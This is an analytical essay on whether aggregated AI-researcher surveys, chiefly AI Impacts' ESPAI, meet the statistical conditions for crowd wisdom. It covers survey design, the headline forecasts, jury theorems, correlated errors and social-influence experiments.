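# Do aggregated expert surveys on AI risk meet the conditions for crowd wisdom?

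## What the surveys ask and what they report

In expert surveys on AI risk, artificial intelligence researchers estimate when machines will be able to do all human work, and how likely this is to end in a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The organisers then combine the answers into a single figure. Such surveys go back to at least 2009. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, and their median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%.

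Nobody yet knows the right answer to either question. The case for taking the figures seriously rests on the respondents' expertise and on the wisdom of crowds, the tendency for the average of many people's guesses to be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. This happens often, but not always. Thousands of researchers have now answered, and how far to trust their average depends first on who they were, exactly what AI Impacts asked them, and how their replies were combined into one number.

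### Medians, means and curves

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a person puts on an event. A single forecast is hard to prove wrong, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. A long series is easier to check, because about one in twenty of the events a good forecaster puts at 5% should happen. An aggregate forecast combines many people's answers into one number or curve, and there is more than one way to combine them.

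The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 11% instead of 62%, the mean would drop to about 6% but the median would stay at 5%. The real answers are skewed in a similar way. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University.

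A researcher may think that human-level AI could come in ten years or in eighty, and a single year cannot express that. AI Impacts therefore collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, and fits a smooth curve to them. The curve is cumulative, meaning that its height at any year is the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it never falls. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the two steps of the processing, fitting a distribution to each response and then aggregating the distributions, both require judgment.

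Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve that starts at zero and has a long right tail, to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. The headline year is the one in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the year the middle respondent gave. For example, if three people put the chance of some event by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's even-odds year although none of them would have named it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a median estimate, which is correct for the averaged curve but does not describe the middle respondent.

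### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

The team gathered about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Some 1,600 of the addresses did not work, and 2,778 people, or 15% of the rest, responded. The 2022 edition was smaller, with 738 respondents, all from NeurIPS and ICML.

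Before the main mailing, the team drew two pilot groups, each 5% of the addresses, and offered one of them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The team estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and deliberately did not mention risk, so that researchers with strong views on risk would have less reason to opt in or stay away. It did include some of the organisers' names and links to earlier editions, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. AI Impacts and its critics disagree about how well these precautions limited response bias.

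No respondent saw every question. Software randomly assigned people to different parts of the questionnaire, and each person estimated dates for only four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked throughout how likely something was to happen within 10, 20 or 50 years (the fixed-years wording). The other half were asked in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90% (the fixed-probabilities wording). Because the assignment was random, a large gap between the two halves' answers must come from the wording rather than from differences between the people.

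Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question. This design has caused a persistent misunderstanding, because a reader who finds that only a quarter of respondents answered one version may conclude that the rest skipped it. Everyone also got a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

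### Two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts asks in two ways when human-level AI will arrive. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

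Under both definitions, respondents should ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every surgeon counts even if no hospital buys it. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before answering the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and of a further job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI forecast draws on 1,714 respondents and the FAOL forecast on 774.

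### The headline results

Almost all the questions stayed the same between editions, so the results of 2016, 2022 and 2023 can stand side by side.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |

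The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 28 years later in the first period and 48 years earlier in the second. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

The two rows of dates also seem inconsistent. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could go unautomated for long, yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and do not know what explains it. They write that, to the extent that both questions describe the same event, the gap would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change of wording that should not matter.

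The 5% in the bottom row of the table is conditional on HLMI, has no date attached, and covers extinction along with anything else a respondent might regard as extremely bad, though people often quote it as a plain probability of extinction. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". Three differently worded questions asked about extinction more directly, and their median answers were 5% or 10%.

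The median held steady, but individual answers varied widely. The mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 9% in 2023, down from 14% in 2022. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%, down from 48% in 2022. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for extremely good outcomes was 10%, half what it was in 2016.

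AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024. Its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", but none had appeared by early December 2026, so the October 2023 answers are still the latest available. Researchers still use them. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed one of the 2023 questions, word for word, to several hundred language models.

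### Other surveys and panels

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, before ESPAI began. The survey most similar to ESPAI is a 2019 one by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who invited 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML and received 524 responses. Respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every edition of ESPAI. This difference may not reflect a change of opinion. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions.

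In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers with AI papers on a large preprint server. They analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026; first report 2025). They object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think a forecasting frame hides the diversity and uncertainty of opinion in the field. Their central, open-ended question was what one thing most worried respondents about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

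This 3% is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability, so the two figures do not contradict each other. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still write down fake news when asked for a single worry. The London team also makes a smaller claim for its numbers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as valuable for what they reveal about researchers' present perceptions of risk, not for any predictive power.

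Newer surveys depart further from ESPAI's questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their judgments after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, a threshold far below extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which is a preference rather than a forecast. As a rough comparison, 35% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 said that slower progress would make them most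 optimistic about humanity's future.

Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute serve as a check on such surveys. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 collected forecasts of human extinction and other disasters from subject experts and from superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asks new questions every month of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public.

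### The organisers' own caveat

Grace and colleagues do not present their averages as reliable predictions. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have a poor record as forecasters. They also warn that respondents disagree so widely on many questions that few can be close to the truth, and that seemingly unimportant changes in wording shift the answers a great deal.

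The first sign, wide disagreement, casts more doubt on the individual forecasts than on their average, which can still be good if the errors fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel. The second is more serious because averaging does not remove an error that a question's wording induces in everyone. The team acknowledges both points. It notes that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings, and so "a question remains as to how informative these aggregate forecasts are".

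## When averaging many judgments works

The classic case of an accurate crowd is a contest at a cattle show in Plymouth, England, in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. The English statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 entries as defective or illegible. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the middle guess of the other 787 was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 pounds.

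Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds, but individual guesses were much less accurate. Half of them fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far guesses typically lie from the mean, was about 62 pounds.

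Galton thought the setting had helped, because the fee kept jokers away, the prize gave people a reason to try, and no speeches swayed their guesses. He also supposed that the competitors knew about as much about cattle as the average voter knows about politics. Perry-Coste (1907) disagreed in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspecting that the great majority were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and had to judge the meat on a living animal as an essential part of their business. If so, the contest is evidence about averages of experts' judgments, which makes it a closer match for a survey of AI researchers. But a butcher learns the true weight of one animal after another, and no AI researcher has had that kind of practice with the arrival of human-level AI.

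### Surowiecki's conditions and Condorcet's theorem

The journalist James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with Galton's ox and named four conditions under which a crowd judges well. Diversity means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an unusual reading of known facts. Independence means that "people's opinions aren't determined by the opinions of those around them" (Surowiecki, quoted in *Collective Wisdom*, 2011). Decentralization means that people can specialise and draw on local knowledge. Aggregation means that there is a method for combining the judgments into one.

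The Plymouth contest met all four conditions, and they make a sensible checklist. But they don't specify how much independence is enough, or what a crowd loses when its members are only partly independent. As worded, they also don't rule out a mistake that every member makes separately. If the ox had been standing on a hidden platform that made it look bigger, all 787 people would have guessed too high, even with private information and separate cards.

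In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. His theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

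The effect is strong even when the voters are mediocre. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The effect reverses when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

Respondents to AI surveys give years and probabilities rather than votes, and a similar theorem covers the average of many numerical estimates. It requires that, given the true value, the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution, and are correct in expectation, meaning that people have no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. The average then converges on the truth as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that mathematicians can weaken the first two requirements a good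 deal. The theorem still requires the absence of bias, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call a suspicious condition.

### The error of an average

A short derivation shows how much each departure from the ideal reduces accuracy. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. The constant bias, B, is the error that everyone shares. The random error differs from person to person and has an expected value of zero and a variance of σ², so σ is the typical size of one person's random error.

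The mean of n people's answers then misses the truth by B plus the average of their random errors. Squaring that sum gives B², the square of the averaged random errors, and a cross term whose expected value is zero. This leaves:

expected squared error of the mean = B² + variance of the mean

Averaging does not reduce B. If a question leads everyone to answer 15 years too early, the mean of ten thousand answers is still 15 years too early.

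The variance of the mean depends on whether people's random errors go together. Adding up n errors produces n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, one for every ordered pair of people. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, each covariance is ρσ². The mean divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the mean = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

In the lecture *Leveraging Diversity*, the political scientist Scott Page gives a version of the formula for people who differ from one another, with the average variance in place of σ² and the average covariance in place of ρσ².

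If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the variance of the mean is σ²/n, so a hundred people cut it to a hundredth of one person's. If the errors are correlated, the group does only as well as some smaller number of fully independent judges. Setting the two variances equal gives that effective number of judges:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table shows how many independent respondents would be equivalent to the 2,778 in the 2023 edition of ESPAI at several levels of error correlation. The last column is based on a typical random error of 30 years per person, a figure chosen only for illustration, and excludes shared error.

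| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of judges | Typical random error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,778 | 0.6 years |
| 0.01 | 97 | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 years |

A correlation of 0.01 between respondents is too weak to notice by comparing two people, but it makes 2,778 respondents equivalent to only about 97 independent judges. Adding more respondents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the first hundred respondents are already equivalent to 9.2 independent judges, and doubling the survey from 2,778 to 5,556 would raise that number only from 9.97 to 9.98.

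Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the geometry behind this result and concluded that an additional expert whose errors correlate with those of the existing experts usually adds very little information. The correlation ρ varies by subject in practice, but Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, treats high correlation between experts as typical and as the main difficulty in combining their opinions.

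A correlation ρ of 0.1 arises when 10% of the variance in people's errors comes from something that affects all of them on that question, and 90% comes from personal quirks. Averaging removes the quirks but leaves the shared component. The only difference between this component and B is that B pushes answers in the same direction on every question of that kind, while the shared component may push them up on one question and down on the next. Nobody can distinguish the two from a single question asked once.

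Neither ρ nor B can be estimated from the spread of the answers. If an error made every respondent's date 20 years too late, the spread would be the same as without the error. A confidence interval computed from the spread therefore reflects only individual quirks. With thousands of respondents, the interval will be narrow, but the true date may still lie far outside it. Estimating ρ or B requires questions whose answers have since become known.

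In Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox, the 787 guesses had a standard deviation of 62 pounds. If the errors were uncorrelated, the mean guess should miss by about 2 pounds. With an error correlation of 0.1, it would typically miss by about 20. It actually missed by less than a pound, as expected if the errors had little in common, though the result of a single contest could also be luck.

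### Diversity and bracketing

The variance formula describes what to expect on average over many cases. Page's diversity prediction theorem is about one set of answers to one question, and it holds exactly, with no assumptions about independence or bias:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

Suppose three people estimate how many years a technology will take to arrive, and they answer 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30. The squared distances of the answers from this mean are 400, 100 and 900, so the variance, which is the average of these, is about 467 however long the technology actually takes.

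| True number of years | Average individual squared error | Variance of the answers | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 567 | 467 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,196 | 467 | 729 |

If the technology arrives after 20 years, the crowd's average is wrong by 10 years. One person guessed too low and another too high, so their errors partly cancel. If it arrives after 3 years, all three guessed too high and the average is wrong by 27 years. The second average is of little use, even though the equation still holds and the three people disagree just as much.

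*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the word "bracketing" for estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. Its importance is easiest to see when errors are measured in years rather than squared years. Suppose the estimates are 10, 20 and 60 years, which average 30. If the truth is 3, all three are too high, and their average error is 27 years. The crowd's error is also 27, so averaging gains nothing over picking one estimate at random. If the truth is 20, the estimates bracket it, and the crowd is off by only 10 years while the average individual error is about 17. Larrick and Soll also found that people often underrate averaging, mistakenly thinking that combining two estimates is no better than relying on a typical one of the two.

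Independent errors make bracketing likely. If each answer is as likely to be too high as too low, two independent judges bracket the truth half the time, and ten all err in the same direction only once in 512 tries. A survey of thousands will nearly always have answers on both sides of the truth. The accuracy of the average then depends on how well the errors balance, and a few people on one side cannot offset a large majority on the other.

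Because the theorem subtracts disagreement from average individual error, more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate if its members stay as accurate on average as before. If they become less accurate, the crowd can too. If the answer of 60 changes to 90 while the truth is still 20, the variance rises from 467 to 1,267, but the average individual squared error rises even more, so the crowd's squared error goes from 100 to 400. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error - Prediction Diversity*, points out that the theorem rearranges a familiar statistical identity, and rejects the idea that it gives anyone a reason to defer to majority opinion. ESPAI's respondents disagree widely, so their mean must have a smaller squared error than they do on average, but their disagreement doesn't show how close the mean is to the truth.

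Averaging benefits from diversity in the answers, not from diversity among the people who give them. A survey can recruit people from many countries who all make the same mistake. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* identifies three conditions for small socially diverse crowds to outperform homogeneous ones. Social identity must predict people's judgments, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average judgments must fall on both sides of the truth. Seven survey studies suggested that real tasks rarely meet these conditions, and the gain from social diversity was typically very small.

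Bracketing is also harder to apply to risks than to dates. Estimates of a date can fall on both sides of the true value. But extinction either happens or does not, so the outcome is 0% or 100%, and every probability in between lies on the same side of it. Forecasts can bracket the truth only if "truth" means the probability that the evidence best supports. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, allow the target to be an objective or rational probability, but admit that this is the more controversial application. Galton could check the guesses against the ox's actual weight, but nobody can look up such a probability afterwards. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's long record on other questions.

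### What independence means

Survey organisers often claim independence because respondents do not see each other's answers. Hiding the answers matters because seeing other people's predictions made predictions more alike and could worsen the crowd's performance in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), cited by Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues. But people use "independence" to mean three different things, and this is only the easiest one to arrange.

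People may also have separate sources, meaning they rely on different evidence, training and methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a team of doctors who all rely on one test to judge whether a woman is pregnant. If the test gives a rare false negative, every doctor will be wrong, even if they never confer. Asking more doctors would help only if some of them ran another test.

Finally, people's errors may be uncorrelated given the truth, so that knowing how far off one person was doesn't help predict how far off another was. Only this kind of independence enters the variance formula, where it means ρ = 0. Separate answers and separate sources matter because they help make errors uncorrelated.

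The words "given the truth" are needed because competent people ought to agree to some extent. If one juror thinks the defendant guilty, a second juror is more likely to think so too, because both are responding to the defendant's actual guilt. This kind of agreement is harmless, but it is a problem if their verdicts are still correlated after taking the truth into account. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunshine puts every juror in a forgiving mood, so their verdicts all lean towards innocence, whatever the defendant did.

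Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions are independent given the truth if no person's opinion influences another's and the truth is the only cause the opinions have in common. They add that these requirements are quite special and have limited real-world significance. People in one profession read the same results, learn the same methods and hear the same predictions, so their opinions have other causes in common. The wording of a survey question is also a common cause, since it reaches every respondent, and it has no bearing on the truth.

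Forecasts also have a common source of error that the Plymouth crowd did not face. The ox already had a weight when people guessed it, while the date of human-level AI depends on events after the survey. A war that stopped production of advanced chips would make many forecasts too early at once, and an unexpected breakthrough would make many too late, even if respondents had relied on entirely separate sources. Careful survey design therefore cannot remove all error correlation from questions about the distant future.

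How much a crowd can gain under these conditions depends on how often the common evidence misleads. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, where each person has a 60% chance of being right, and the wrong way on the rest, where each has a 40% chance. One person is then right 56% of the time. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the jury theorem, the majority is right more often as the group grows, approaching but never exceeding 80% of the time. But on the misleading questions a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and nobody can identify those questions from the vote alone, because it splits about 60 to 40 on every question.

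Keeping people apart also has a disadvantage, because people who confer may correct each other and become more accurate individually, even as their errors become more alike. Suppose ten people each have a typical error of 30 years, with no correlation between their errors, and a discussion halves their individual errors but raises the correlation to 0.3. The typical error of their average falls only from 9.5 years to 9.1, so the loss of independence roughly cancels the gain in individual accuracy. The discussion would improve the average more if it taught them more, but would make it worse if it only spread the loudest person's view.

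### An average can beat its members and still be wrong

A crowd can be wise even if its members' judgments are biased or not independent, depending on how "wise" is defined. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member drawn at random. The weights can be equal or unequal, and the draw can favour some members, such as the more skilled.

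By this standard, a crowd counts as wise even under very poor conditions. Suppose n people have the same shared error B, equal variances σ², and an average correlation ρ between their individual errors. A member picked at random has an expected squared error of B² + σ². The simple mean of their judgments has an expected squared error of B² + σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which can equal the individual's but never exceed it, because ρ is at most 1. Both expressions include B², so even a large shared error doesn't affect the difference between them.

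Averaging does not remove an error that all respondents share. Suppose everyone's answers lean 50 years too late and individual quirks add a typical error of 10 years. A random respondent then has a typical error of about 51 years, while the average of a large crowd of independent respondents is off by about 50. The crowd does better by only about a year, so its date would still be a poor basis for planning.

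In a 2011 study of sports betting by Simmons and colleagues, participants made systematically biased predictions, and the researchers manipulated the betting information to increase the bias. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the crowd still beat the individuals in every version of the experiment, although it was not particularly accurate. Whether this counts as crowd wisdom depends on whether the standard is doing better than a random bettor or predicting the game well.

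Davis-Stober and colleagues show that a crowd improves most on its members when their errors are negatively correlated rather than uncorrelated, so that one person tends to be high when another is low. A less skilled person with unusual views can therefore sometimes improve a group more than another skilled person who thinks like the rest. In a large survey, however, the average correlation can be only slightly negative. The variance of a mean cannot be negative, so the average correlation among the errors of 2,778 people with equal error variances cannot fall below −1/2,777.

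Surowiecki's conditions are not sufficient either. A misleading question can push thousands of people's answers in the same direction, even if those people hold different information, answer alone and have uncorrelated random errors. The mean of their answers will then have almost no variance, but it will be centered on the wrong value.

An average can also be less accurate than its best member. Imagine one expert with a typical error of 5 years and two novices with typical errors of 30 years, all unbiased and uncorrelated. The simple mean of the three has a typical error of about 14 years, which is much better than a member chosen at random but much worse than the expert. Weighting each person by accuracy reduces the error to 4.9 years, slightly better than the expert alone. This fits Davis-Stober and colleagues' finding that a weighted average is almost always preferable to picking the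 single best member. But setting the weights requires evidence of who is accurate, and for questions about human-level AI there is no earlier run of the same event to provide it.

The weaker standard is enough for someone, such as a journalist, who has to choose between one researcher's date and the survey average without knowing how skilled that researcher is. They should usually take the average. Governments and companies that use 2047 or 5% as a planning figure need the stronger claim that the average is close to the truth, which requires B and ρ to be small.

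### The tests for the AI surveys

With 2,778 respondents, the uncorrelated part of the error in ESPAI's averages is already tiny, and an error correlation of only 0.01 would contribute far more to the variance of the mean. Whether the averages deserve trust therefore depends almost entirely on the errors respondents share.

The most direct test is whether the experts' errors are uncorrelated, but the main questions cannot be tested this way yet because their outcomes are unknown. AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed. If most respondents missed in the same direction on many of these tasks, the natural explanation is a high correlation or a shared error, although related tasks do not count as separate trials.

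Another test is whether respondents have different information. This is one of the main things that determine ρ, and one can examine it before any forecast comes due. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll links bracketing to people who approach a task differently, with different information and training. It is an open question how far this holds for researchers who publish at the same six venues.

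The remaining test is whether the question itself biases everyone's answers in the same direction. ESPAI's random assignment of wordings is most useful for this test. If the groups' answers differ, at least one wording biases them, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also can't detect a bias that is equal in both wordings, because the groups will then agree.

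## Whether researchers' errors are independent

AI Impacts writes to each ESPAI respondent individually, and nobody sees a colleague's dates or probabilities before giving their own. But people who never confer can still make the same mistake. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in isolated cubicles and earned money for good guesses. In the first round, their median guess was too low on all six questions, and less than half the true figure on three. If a median were as likely to be too high as too low, all six would fall on the same side only once in 32 tries.

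ESPAI's respondents are also partly exposed to each other's views. The invitation links to the results of past editions, and some people have taken the survey before. AI Impacts argues that the linked documents do not foreground extinction risk, but a researcher who follows the link can read the dates that earlier respondents forecast before giving their own. Many may already know them, since the paper on the first edition was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

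The evidence on whether earlier results influence later answers is mixed. The HLMI date barely changed between the first two editions, which could mean that respondents stayed close to the published figure or that they hadn't changed their minds. In 2023, however, the combined forecast moved far from the published one. On extinction, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Few of them are likely to have known the earlier results, so copying is a poor explanation for the 5%. Their answers could still share another cause, such as a habit of writing 5% for anything unlikely.

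### What happens when people see each other's estimates

The Zurich students answered each question five times, in groups of 12. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average from the previous round on two, and saw a chart of everyone's answers so far on two. Pay depended only on accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

When students could see other people's answers, their estimates drew together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues warn that a government advised by such a group would trust its advice more because the opinions were so close together, without good reason.

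Seeing other answers made the students more accurate on average, although it did not improve the group's average answer. Page's diversity prediction theorem implies that the average individual error must fall if disagreement shrinks while the crowd's error stays about the same.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment and found that the average can improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online and gave them tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food from a photograph. In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralized network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, and another 40 formed a centralized network around one highly connected person. Participants first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing their contacts' average answer. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

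| Change in the decentralized groups after two revisions | |
|---|---|
| Spread of the answers (standard deviation) | −43% |
| Average individual error | −23% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% |

The mean improved because people whose first answers were further off revised them more, while more accurate people tended to keep theirs and so drew the group towards them. In the centralized groups, the estimate improved if the central person's answer was on the same side of it as the truth, and otherwise got worse.

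Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four such experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They concluded that no pattern of influence is best in every case. Groups had smaller errors with evenly spread influence when the first answers resembled a bell curve, and with concentrated influence when the answers had a long tail of very high values. A few extreme guesses can pull a simple average far off, but an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as interacting particles, also concludes that whether influence helps or harms a group depends on its initial diversity and accuracy.

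These results make it hard to say whether influence among AI researchers helps or hurts. Influence in the field is uneven, since a few famous scientists reach nearly everyone through interviews and open letters. Forecast dates also have a long tail, as they cannot be in the past but can be centuries ahead. On Almaatouq and colleagues' analysis, concentrated influence might therefore help. But the famous scientists became influential through their research rather than a record of good forecasts. If they are wrong about the date, many others may be wrong in the same direction. ESPAI's answers vary too widely for wholesale copying, but a few prominent views could still have a weaker influence on respondents.

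### Shared training and shared evidence

Experts can also make similar errors because they learn from the same sources, and people who publish at the same six AI venues share much of their training and reading. Grace and colleagues note that in the year before the 2023 survey, these researchers also saw the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and the start of government efforts to regulate AI.

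Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, built a mathematical model of why experts' opinions agree. In the model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of cues (pieces of evidence such as medical tests or past stock prices) plus random noise. Opinions correlate more strongly when experts give the cues similar weights and when the cues rise and fall together. In most cases, the correlation between the cues has the greatest influence.

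Under the model, experts' opinions agree strongly even when the experts disagree about which evidence matters. Suppose two experts see the same five cues and each gives the top-ranked cue five times as much weight as the bottom-ranked one, but their rankings are unrelated. If the cues correlate at 0.5 and noise adds a ninth to the variance of each opinion, the two opinions correlate at 0.87. If the cues are uncorrelated, the figure is still 0.74, because both experts use all five. AI forecasters' cues probably include benchmark scores, spending on computing power and the abilities of the newest chatbots. These have risen together, so a researcher who watches one will tend to get the same impression as a colleague who watches another.

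Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 baseball enthusiasts in four groups, who rated players from a few statistics. Each group saw a different set of statistics. The average correlation between members' ratings ranged from 0.61 in the group with the least correlated statistics to 0.88 in the group with the most correlated. The model correctly ranked the groups by correlation, and its predictions were within 0.08 of the observed values. Earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting its sales of pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

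None of these figures can be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number of judges, because they include the agreement that comes from tracking the same truth. Broomell and Budescu tried to isolate that agreement by calculating the lowest correlation between experts that the accuracy of their cues would require. In their examples, this minimum never exceeded 0.5, and the correlation the model predicted was always at least halfway from the minimum to 1. Shared evidence can therefore produce much more agreement than accuracy requires. In the model, experts who have three or more cues available are uncorrelated only if they use entirely different cues and the cues themselves are uncorrelated, which Broomell and Budescu consider very rare.

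*Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) found in three studies that decision-makers were more confident when their advisers agreed, but that their confidence did not respond to how correlated the advisers' evidence was. Readers who are reassured because thousands of researchers answered a survey may likewise overlook how correlated the researchers' evidence is.

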